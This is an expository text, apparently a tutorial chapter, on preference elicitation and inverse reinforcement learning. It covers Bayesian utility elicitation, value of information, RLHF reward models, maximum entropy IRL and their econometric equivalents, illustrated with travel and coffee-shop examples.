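A learner has a reason to ask few questions if each one may slightly change what a person likes. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, point out that people also find questions about utility difficult, tire of them, and often give inconsistent answers even after training. Their method therefore asks questions only until it can recommend a good decision, without trying to recover the person's whole utility function.

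The learner begins with a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have, which it can estimate from other people who faced the same decision. It then goes round a loop:

1. It works out which decision is best on average under the current distribution.
2. It calculates how much the answer to each possible question would be expected to improve that decision, and stops if no answer is worth the trouble of getting it.
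3. Otherwise it asks the most valuable question.
4. It updates the distribution on the answer by Bayes' rule and starts again.

### Gambles and comparisons

One kind of question is the standard gamble, which the Cardiff lottery illustrated. In medicine, an interviewer might describe a health condition and a pill that cures it with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a painless death, and ask whether the patient would take the pill. Interviewers usually find the value of $p$ at which the patient is indifferent before moving on to another condition, but Chajewska and her co-authors may move on after asking about a single value. If the patient would take the pill, her utility for the condition is below $p$, and the learner discards every utility function that puts it higher. One careless answer can therefore permanently rule out her true utility function. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference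 Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) avoids this by assuming that every answer has a fixed chance of being wrong, 3% in most of its experiments.

A simpler kind of question asks which of two things the person prefers. The usual model of the answer is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, U(A))}{\exp(\eta\, U(A)) + \exp(\eta\, U(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\eta\,[U(A) - U(B)])}.$$

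This is softmax choice with two options, so a learner can use the same rule for answers as for demonstrations. The second form is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. Mistakes become rarer as the gap in utility between the options grows. With a fixed error rate, mistakes are equally likely whatever the gap, although Chajewska and colleagues observe that answers are least reliable near the point of indifference.

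Suppose a travel assistant is trying to learn how much a passenger values each minute saved. It considers 0.10 and 0.50 pounds equally likely, and it measures utility in pounds with $\eta = 1$. It asks, "Would you pay 3 pounds to save 10 minutes?" If a minute is worth 0.10 pounds, she would lose 2 pounds by paying, and the model predicts a 12% chance that she says yes. If a minute is worth 0.50 pounds, she would gain 2 pounds, and the predicted chance is 88%. After a yes, the probability that a minute is worth 0.50 pounds rises from 50% to 88%, and after a no it falls to 12%.

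Asking about a price of 0.50 pounds instead would be less useful, because she would probably say yes whether a minute is worth 0.10 pounds to her (62%) or 0.50 pounds (99%). A yes would raise the probability of the higher value to only 61%. A no would be strong evidence for the lower value, but the assistant should expect that answer only 19% of the time.

### Information gain and value of information

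Information gain, which also enters into an active inference agent's choice of plan, puts a number on this difference. For a question, it is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the person's utility function:

$$IG(q) = H(y \mid q) - \sum_u P(u)\, H(y \mid u, q).$$

Here $y$ is the answer to question $q$, and $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that is only noise. For the 3-pound question, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.53, so the gain is about 0.47 bits. For the 0.50-pound question, the terms are 0.71 and 0.52, so the gain is about 0.19 bits.

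These figures depend on the noise model. Doubling the amounts in the first question to "6 pounds to save 20 minutes" would raise the gain to 0.87 bits, because the gap in utility doubles while the noise stays the same. If people make larger errors with larger sums, much of that improvement disappears.

Information gain roughly matches human judgement of which question narrows down the possibilities more. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When* (2026), one annotator compared 200 pairs of questions and picked the question with the higher information gain in 153 of them (76.5%).

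But a learner that has to make a decision needs to know whether an answer could change it. The value of information measures this as the expected utility of deciding after the answer, minus that of deciding now:

$$VOI(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d) \mid y] \;-\; \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)].$$

Suppose the assistant must decide whether to book a faster train that saves 30 minutes and costs 2 pounds more. Half an hour is worth either 3 or 15 pounds to the passenger, so she should take the faster train either way. The 3-pound question still yields 0.47 bits of information, but its value is zero because the answer can't change the decision.

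When the faster train costs 6 pounds more, taking it loses the passenger 3 pounds if her time is worth little and gains her 9 if it is worth a lot. Without asking, the assistant would book it, for an expected gain of 3 pounds. The 3-pound question is now worth 78 pence. Asking whether she would pay 2 pounds to save 10 minutes gives less information, 0.41 bits, but is worth more, 88 pence. The assistant would book the faster train anyway, so only an answer of no can change its decision. A passenger who values her time highly is less likely to say no by mistake at 2 pounds than at 3, and acting on that mistake would cost her 9 pounds.

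Whichever way she answers the 2-pound question, any second question about the price of 10 minutes would be worth at most about 27 pence. If she would pay up to 50 pence to avoid answering a question, the assistant should ask once and then book. It will still be unsure what her time is worth. After a yes, for example, the higher value has a probability of 78%.

### Planning a series of questions

Chajewska and colleagues applied their method to prenatal testing, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Their model had 108 outcomes. They took the utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study, estimated the initial distribution from four fifths of the women, and tested the method on the rest.

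The method stopped asking questions when the expected loss from acting on the current estimate fell below a threshold. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.28. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was at most 0.015. The researchers took the answers from recorded utilities, so they did not test the method on respondents who might tire or contradict themselves.

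In a standard gamble, the learner can choose any value of $p$ between 0 and 1. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when utilities are independent of one another, the most valuable $p$ is always one at which two courses of action are equally good. The learner therefore has only finitely many values to evaluate, and it can find them quickly.

Their method evaluates each question as if it were the last. Boutilier gives an example of how this can fail, in which six outcomes form a circle. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, but the learner doesn't know which two. The learner can choose a safe option worth about 0.75 or one of six risky options, each of which leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability.

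Suppose the learner asks about one outcome and finds that the user values it highly. Two pairs are still possible, and the best risky option is worth 0.95 if the learner guesses the right pair and 0.5 if it doesn't. The average is 0.725, so the safe option is still better. Since no single answer can change the decision, every question has a value of zero and the learner asks nothing. Yet three well-chosen questions, answered accurately, would always identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. In Boutilier's example, each question reduces utility by only 0.02.

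To take account of later questions, Boutilier treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and has to act on a probability distribution over states. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which the model assumes stays fixed while she answers. The learner can ask a question or end the process with a decision. The value of holding a distribution $P$ is

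$$V(P) = \max\Big\{ \max_d EU(d, P),\;\; \max_q \Big[ -c(q) + \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, V(P_y) \Big] \Big\},$$

where $c(q)$ is the cost of question $q$ and $P_y$ is the distribution after answer $y$. Because $V$ appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of every question it might lead to.

Solving this equation exactly is practical only for tiny problems. With 20 possible questions and two answers to each, there are about $10^{16}$ possible sequences of ten questions and answers. The usual exact methods for POMDPs also require a finite set of states, but utilities vary continuously. Each noisy answer can split every piece of the learner's distribution in two, so one piece can become over a thousand after ten answers.

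Boutilier approximated $V$ in advance, which took over three hours for a problem with just four outcomes. Choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was so loose that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, so it is not clear that looking ahead with a poor approximation is better than not looking ahead. Wang and Boutilier's method needs no initial distribution. It chooses questions to reduce minimax regret, the smallest worst-case loss that the learner can guarantee across all utility functions consistent with the answers so far.

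### Comparing whole behaviours

People can also compare two stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot. The learner then replaces $U$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with the discounted return of each stretch, and looks for a reward function that makes the observed answers probable. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, do this for rewards that combine several objectives with unknown weights. The learner cannot tell how much a person cares about an objective, such as a car's speed, if the two behaviours in every pair score the same on it. Cherukuri and Lala therefore assume that the pairs differ in enough ways to cover every objective. Under that assumption, the number of comparisons they derive grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as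 many comparisons.

In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied the elicitation loop to this problem, calling it active preference-based reward learning. Their program generated pairs of simulated driving manoeuvres and chose each pair so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weightings as possible.

In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted list of features with a neural network. People compared short clips of a program's behaviour, and the network learned a reward function that predicted their choices. The program then used reinforcement learning to collect more of this learned reward, while people compared clips of its new behaviour. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers later used it to train language models. Annotators compare two responses, and the developers fit a reward model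 $r$ by minimising

$$-\sum \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\,r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\,]\right)}.$$

They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This keeps the Bradley-Terry model but drops much of the elicitation loop, because the result is usually a single reward function for everyone. If half the annotators prefer detail and half prefer brevity, the reward model learns to score detailed and brief responses about equally, and neither group gets the responses it prefers.

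### Language models that ask

Language models make it possible again to learn individual users' preferences by asking them questions, since a model can word its own questions and interpret free-form answers. A model doesn't necessarily do this well without help. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences produced a response that suited the user less than a generic one.

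Training can improve the questions a model asks. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised the ROUGE score of Google's small Gemma model from 0.4 to 0.68. ROUGE measures how much the wording of the model's questions overlaps with that of reference questions. The higher score shows that the model learned to ask the kind of question in its training data, but it doesn't show that the answers led to better decisions.

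M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a language model to recover missing details by asking questions. They removed up to 15 details from each of a set of photograph descriptions and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model's reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. With one question per missing detail, it recovered 78% of them, compared with 28% before training. When neither model could ask questions, the trained model recovered about 14%, no better than the untrained one, so the improvement came from its questions and not from better guessing.

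They then tested the two models on 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant saw a target image, wrote a request for it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. The image's similarity to the target rose by 0.0160 instead of 0.0085, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. However, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so participants read and wrote more text overall. When the model controlled when to stop questioning simulated users, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

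The participants had a fixed target in front of them, so this tests how well people can communicate something they already know. A person planning a kitchen or a holiday may not have such a target in mind. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to people whose preferences are uncertain or still developing.

Bose and colleagues separate learning about people in general from learning about one person. Their system, CAPE, first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who dislike a conversational tone tend to want formal definitions. CAPE then asks a new user five questions, chosen mostly by information gain, and predicts the preferences it hasn't asked about. On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response based on the user's full profile, CAPE averaged 80.8 over four sets of problems.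 A language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose the questions scored 68.5. CAPE's model of preferences has about 12,000 parameters, while the language model has 8 billion.

Assuming that every user has average preferences, without asking any questions, scores about 75.5 across the same four sets, so five questions added only about five points. Choosing the questions adaptively saved only about one question compared with asking them in random order. Most of CAPE's advantage over the language model comes from knowing what people generally like. All of the users were simulated.

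Some systems give a language model a description of the user's wishes, ask it how much the user would pay for various options, and fit a utility function to its answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models' answers are a poor substitute for asking the user, though people's own answers can be inconsistent too.

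### Answers that depend on the question

All of these methods assume that the person has a utility function before anyone asks about it, which psychologists have long questioned. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In a preference reversal, a person chooses $A$ over $B$ but gives $B$ the higher score when rating each on a numerical scale. In a framing effect, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that 10% of patients die.

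The travel assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose the passenger would not pay 3 pounds to save 10 minutes, but would also refuse a train that is 10 minutes slower to save 3 pounds. The first answer implies that 10 minutes are worth less than 3 pounds to her, and the second that they are worth more. If the assistant asks only the first question, it becomes 88% confident that a minute is worth 0.10 pounds. If it asks only the second, it becomes 88% confident that a minute is worth 0.50 pounds. If it asks both, it returns to 50%, as though she had not answered. It attributes the contradiction to random error, but the error is systematic, since she may prefer whichever arrangement the question presents as the existing one.

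One reply is that a variable preference is still a preference. If someone chooses $A$ in 75% of contexts, a probabilistic model such as Bradley-Terry can record a weak preference for $A$. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when the variation comes from considerations that matter to the person, but not when she has no opinion or when her answer depends on the wording or order of the options. The passenger's case is of the last kind, and no value of $\eta$ would fix it.

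They propose testing for such cases by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options. In an analysis of two sets of annotation data, they found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The judgements in RLHF data can thus depend on whose answers count as preferences. Consistency isn't sufficient either, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every test while answering a different question from the one the designers had in mind.

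Another approach is to change the way people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge behaviour the way a chosen preference model assumes, and separately tried rewording the question. Both led to more accurate reward functions, although the effect of rewording varied with the task and the model. This approach is useful when people share the designer's goal and need help comparing clips, but it is harder to justify when the designer is trying to learn what people want, because the training might replace their own standard with the designer's. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this objection more broadly, arguing that a system that helps construct preferences also helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy.

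A learner can also let people check its conclusions. In an experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a model writes plain-language statements of the preferences it has inferred for a person, who then keeps or removes each one. If the assistant did this, the passenger might notice that she endorses neither of its estimates.

The most practical defence against wording effects may be to ask questions that don't require a precise answer. In the prenatal study, the probabilities in the questions were on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference, where a small wording effect is unlikely to change her answer. This helps when people have firm preferences and the learner needs only a rough idea of them, but not when someone has never thought about the matter and may have an opinion mainly because she was asked.

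## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

A learner that only observes behaviour can't create an opinion by asking for one. But it can't choose which decisions it observes, and most of them are steps in a longer plan. These steps can reveal how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, which a single choice between two things cannot.

Suppose a woman stands in a street with a tea shop one step to her left and a coffee shop three steps to her right. Each drink brings a reward when she reaches it, the empty steps bring none, and her discount factor is 0.9. She walks to the coffee. Had both drinks stood in front of her, taking the coffee would have shown only that she liked it at least as much as tea. Here the coffee comes on the third step, so its reward counts for only $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of its full size. If she is choosing optimally,

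$$0.81\, r_{\text{coffee}} \ge r_{\text{tea}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_{\text{coffee}} \ge 1.23\, r_{\text{tea}}.$$

If the coffee shop then moves one step further away and she goes for tea instead, coffee is worth at most 1.37 times as much as tea. The two walks give a lower and an upper bound on the ratio, much as a standard gamble bounds a utility by varying a probability.

The learner can infer less from her later steps. After one step towards the coffee, both shops are two steps away, and carrying on shows only that she likes coffee at least as much as tea. The bound also depends on her discount factor, which she never reveals. If it were 0.99, the same walk would show only that the ratio is at least 1.02. The learner also has to assume that she likes tea, because someone who dislikes both drinks but has to have one might walk to the coffee to put it off.

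### Optimality as a set of inequalities

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turns this reasoning into a general method. The learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the action $\pi(s)$ that the observed agent takes in every state. It lists the unknown rewards, one per state, in a vector $r$. If $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed actions, the values of the states are

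$$v = r + \gamma P_\pi v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r.$$

The observed policy is optimal if, in every state, the observed action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action $a$ would:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

The learner knows everything here except $r$, so these are linear inequalities in $r$, which computers can handle in large numbers. However, any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, satisfies them all, because it makes every policy optimal.

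To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell use a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. It favours rewards that make the observed action clearly better than the next best one, and penalises large rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it as maximising

$$\sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} m(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|,$$

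where $m(s,a)$ is the margin by which the observed action beats $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The inequalities still apply, and no reward may exceed a fixed size. Without that limit, doubling every reward would double every margin.

In the street, suppose the learner sets the reward of the empty squares to zero and allows rewards between −1 and 1 for the drinks. The margins at the three squares she walks from add up to $1.171\, r_{\text{coffee}} - r_{\text{tea}}$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the linear program returns 1 for coffee and −1 for tea. Between 1 and about 1.17, it returns 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and above that it returns zero for both. The woman has given no sign that she dislikes tea, and a reward of 0.5 for it would fit her walk just as well. The program returns −1 only because a lower reward for tea widens the margin. (Bayesian IRL avoids picking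 one answer by giving every candidate a probability.)

Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold for $\lambda$ above which the answer is the all-zero reward. They suggest using a value just below it, which in the street example gives a sensible reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea. They tested the method on a 16 by 16 grid and gave the program the complete optimal policy. In 1.65 seconds it found a reward function with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one. A similarity of 1 would mean the same pattern, and a random reward would score around 0. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the original in 94% of the squares. The other 6% are presumably ties, since the inequalities guarantee that the original policy is also optimal under the recovered reward. A robot that broke those ties differently could still do things the expert never did.

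People rarely supply a complete and consistent policy. Someone running errands may go left through a square on the way to one shop and right through it on the way to the next. No single reward function for the squares makes both moves clearly best, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. To avoid this, they divide the record wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward function to each part. In their example, however, they give the program the times of the changes.

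*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a different remedy. The observed action should beat every alternative by a margin of 1, but the learner may accept a shortfall in return for a penalty. The all-zero reward falls short everywhere, so it is now penalised.

### Matching what the expert achieves

Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm for cases where the learner has only recorded trajectories, not the whole policy. As The Gradient explains, this algorithm replaces the list of rewards with a weighted combination of features. In driving, one feature might record whether the car is in the right lane and another whether it has just hit something. Abbeel and Ng built on this idea, but aimed to match the expert's performance without necessarily recovering the reward function.

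If $\phi(s)$ is the list of features in state $s$ and $w$ the list of unknown weights, the reward is $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. As long as the length of $w$ is at most 1,

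$$\left| w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right| \le \|w\|\, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon.$$

This holds for every such $w$, so the learner can perform nearly as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants.

For instance, suppose the woman goes for coffee on 60% of days and for tea on 40%. Her feature expectations are 0.4 for tea and $0.6 \times 0.81 = 0.486$ for coffee. A robot that fetches coffee on a random 60% of days and tea on the rest, along the same routes, matches both numbers. Its choices are then worth as much to her on average as her own, whatever value she places on each drink. But the same bound means the robot does no better than she does, so if the tea days are mistakes, it repeats them.

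Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a match in the following steps:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

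Some mixture of the policies in the collection then comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert. The weights from step 2 only separate the expert from the learner's earlier policies, and Abbeel and Ng stress that these weights may differ from the expert's own.

One of the researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway by driving for two minutes in each of five styles. After 30 rounds, a person inspected the resulting policies and chose one for each style. When the driver had tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was 0.234. The learned policy was in collision 13% of the time, compared with 12% in the demonstration, but it was in the middle lane only 32% of the time, compared with 47% in the demonstration. The weight on collisions was −0.077 when the driver had avoided other cars, and close to zero (0.009) when he had stayed in the middle lane and ignored them.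 These weights make sense, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

With $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's value with probability $1 - \delta$. For the 15 features of the driving test, a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, that is about 19,000 demonstrations. The test used one per style. The formula allows for the worst case, but the driving test also had no true reward function against which to measure a loss, so it can't show how pessimistic the formula is.

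Their other experiment used grids of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's actions in squares where it had seen them, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations.

### Maximum entropy

Matching feature expectations leaves open which policy to use, since many can produce the same totals. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits the learner to nothing beyond the match. If $f(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals along a trajectory $\xi$, and the environment is deterministic, this distribution is

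$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(w \cdot f(\xi'))}.$$

This is softmax choice among whole trajectories, with the inverse temperature absorbed into the weights. The learner looks for the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is simple:

$$\nabla_w = \underbrace{\bar f}_{\text{observed features}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[f(\xi)]}_{\text{expected features}}.$$

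If the agent collects more of a feature than the current weights predict, the learner raises that feature's weight. When the gradient reaches zero, the predicted amount of each feature matches the amount the agent collects.

Suppose the woman who chooses coffee 60% of the time has only two possible trajectories, the direct routes to the two shops. With both weights at zero, the model predicts each route half the time, so the expected totals are 0.5 for tea and 0.405 for coffee. The observed totals are 0.4 for tea and 0.486 for coffee. The learner therefore lowers the weight on tea and raises the weight on coffee until the model predicts coffee 60% of the time, which happens at weights of about −0.24 for tea and 0.20 for coffee.

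Again the learner infers a negative reward for tea, this time because it started from zero. Her choices show only that the trip for coffee is worth $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, more than the trip for tea. Rewards of 1 for tea and 1.74 for coffee would fit equally well. Unlike the linear program, though, this method can learn from someone who varies her choices. The all-zero reward also no longer fits her behaviour, because it predicts that she takes both routes equally often.

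In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied this probabilistic approach to the routes of 25 taxi drivers, recorded over more than 100,000 miles. Softmax choice allows for drivers sometimes taking different roads between the same two places.

In an uncertain environment, multiplying each trajectory's weight by its chance of occurring makes the model treat good luck as if the agent could choose it. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 5 for certain or a 10% chance of a reward of 10. The gamble has an expected value of only 1, but the model predicts that the agent will gamble 94% of the time, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare success.

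Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version, avoids this by averaging over chance events first and then applying softmax to each decision:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_a \exp(\eta\, Q(s,a)).$$

With $\eta = 1$, the predicted chance of gambling drops to 2%. This $Q$ differs slightly from the ordinary action value, because $V$ is larger than the value of the best action whenever more than one action is available. A crossroads with four equally good exits is worth $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, more than a square with only one such exit. If a real person doesn't care about having options, the learner may infer that she dislikes something about crossroads.

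### The same model in econometrics

Economists had arrived at these equations earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust developed a well-known model of this kind to explain when a maintenance superintendent replaced bus engines. In such models, the decision maker always takes the action with the highest total value. Each action's total value is its regular reward $r(s,a)$ plus a private shock, which she can see and the researcher can't. For instance, tea might be worth more to her than usual on a cold morning.

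The researcher assumes that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a given action is best is then exactly the softmax probability, and the average value of the best action is the logarithm in the formula for $V$, up to a constant. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that once the scale and average of the shocks are fixed appropriately, the two models give the same action values, policy and distribution over trajectories, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them.

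But the difference between private shocks and mistakes matters to anyone who wants to help the woman. If she goes for tea on 40% of days because of private shocks, she makes the right choice every day, and an assistant that always brought coffee would often disappoint her. If she goes for tea by mistake, the same assistant would choose better than she does.

Because the models are equivalent, each field can use the other's methods. Rust's method tries a reward function, solves the whole planning problem for it, checks how well the solution predicts the observed choices, and adjusts the reward function. Maximum entropy IRL has the same structure, since the learner must solve the planning problem again to find the expected features each time it changes the weights. Both methods therefore require a lot of computation.

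In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut that starts from how often people choose each action. Under softmax choice, the logarithm of the odds between two actions directly gives the difference in their values, like the 0.41 for coffee over tea. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) similarly estimate the expert's policy first, then calculate a reward function from it, using least squares to pick one of the many that fit.

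Econometrics also offers results on which extra assumptions would narrow down the reward function. Machine learning offers methods that can handle more states than the classical techniques can, and some methods that do not require estimating the transition probabilities separately.

### How much data is enough

In most earlier guarantees for IRL, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, as it does when learning from comparisons of whole behaviours. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of $1/n$ for maximum causal entropy IRL with linear rewards, so halving the error takes only twice as many demonstrations. It measures error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the expert's policy and the learned policy give to whole trajectories.

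In the simplest case, the environment is deterministic and the expert does choose by softmax with the assumed features. Their results then imply an average divergence of about $d/(2n)$ for large $n$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 15 features, that is 0.075 nats after 100 demonstrations and 0.0075 after 1,000. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Abbeel and Ng's figure of 19,000, because that figure concerns loss in value rather than divergence.

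The squared error in the learner's estimate of the weights falls as $1/n$, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on this rate in the simplest case. They also assume that any change in the weights would change the expert's behaviour somewhere, because the learner couldn't detect a change that didn't.

Their guarantee doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state. It also holds when no reward function of the assumed form fits the expert exactly; the learner then approaches the best available approximation. In environments with chance events, though, they don't know whether any algorithm can both make the best use of the data and run in a reasonable time. They say experiments are still needed to see how their purely mathematical results carry over to practical problems.

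IRL needs fewer demonstrations than copying when the expert's reward function is simpler than the expert's policy. In Abbeel and Ng's grids, for example, the reward function had 64 unknown numbers, while the copying program had to find an action for each of 16,384 squares. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that copying achieves the same rate as IRL when a policy with $d$ parameters can describe the expert, even though copying ignores the knowledge of the environment that IRL uses.

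### Demonstrations for language models

The same comparison applies to language models. A model writing text is an agent in an MDP whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of one). Developers often train such models to make the tokens in demonstrations as probable as possible, which is a form of copying.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this kind of copying is equivalent to IRL with a particular set of reward functions, in which an action's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the policy. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a token with a probability of 50% has a reward of −0.69 and a token with a probability of 1% has a reward of −4.6. A model trained to imitate text has therefore already done IRL, but in an unhelpful sense, because the inferred reward function is as complicated as the model and rewards whatever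 the writers tended to write, even where they wrote badly.

IRL could add something if it used simpler reward functions, such as one with ten weights on qualities like accuracy and brevity. By the $d/(2n)$ formula, 500 demonstrations would reduce the average divergence to about 0.01 nats for an entire text. But this assumes that someone has listed the right qualities and that writers choose among texts by softmax. Both assumptions are doubtful. Conversations are harder still because the model doesn't control what the user says next. The environment is then no longer deterministic, so matching features can give different weights from maximizing the likelihood of the observed conversations.

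### Do people infer rewards or imitate?

People also learn by watching others, and could either copy the choices they see or work out what makes those choices worthwhile. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two ways of learning. Their 43 participants watched an agent choose between slot machines that dispensed three kinds of food with different probabilities. Only the agent could see which food came out. On a third of the trials, participants chose a machine themselves, knowing that one of these choices would determine what they ate at the end.

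Each participant watched two agents, one with tastes in food similar to their own and one with dissimilar tastes. Both agents were computer programs, but the participants believed they were real people. Participants had already learned the agents' tastes by watching them choose between pairs of foods, and all of them could rank the foods correctly for both agents. The slot machine task reverses the usual IRL problem, because the participants knew what the agent wanted and had to infer what the machines were likely to dispense.

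Copying the dissimilar agent would lead participants to the food they liked least. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also let their imitation model reverse the agent's preferences. Someone who used this strategy imperfectly should choose the best machine less often and the worst machine more often with the dissimilar agent than with the other agent, and the middle machine equally often with both. Instead, participants chose their best machine about equally often with both agents, but with the dissimilar agent they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often.

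A model that inferred the machines' hidden probabilities predicted choices better than the imitation model for almost every participant, and the middle machine accounted for most of the difference. The inference model also did better than a model in which participants learned only how the agent ranked the machines. This is good evidence that people can infer hidden rewards from someone's choices, at least when they know that person's tastes and have heard that the machines differ. However, each choice was separate, so participants never had to interpret a plan like the walk past the nearer tea shop.

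The participants' brains were also scanned while they watched the agent. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, tracked the chosen machine's value to the agent, even when the agent's tastes were the opposite of the participant's. Collette and colleagues found no region that tracked the machine's value to the participant. Participants with a stronger dorsomedial prefrontal signal while watching the dissimilar agent also tended to choose better for themselves, with a modest correlation of 0.39.

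## Inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation

The participants in the slot machine experiment used an agent's choices as evidence about something hidden, much as the travel assistant used a passenger's answers. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat both as one statistical problem, in which a learner looks for the utilities that best account for someone's choices.

The simplest case is a single question, such as "Would you pay 3 pounds to save 10 minutes?", which is an MDP with one state and two actions, either of which ends the process. In a longer MDP, the learner applies the same softmax formula but must solve a planning problem to find the value of each action.

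### A prior on rewards and a prior on policies

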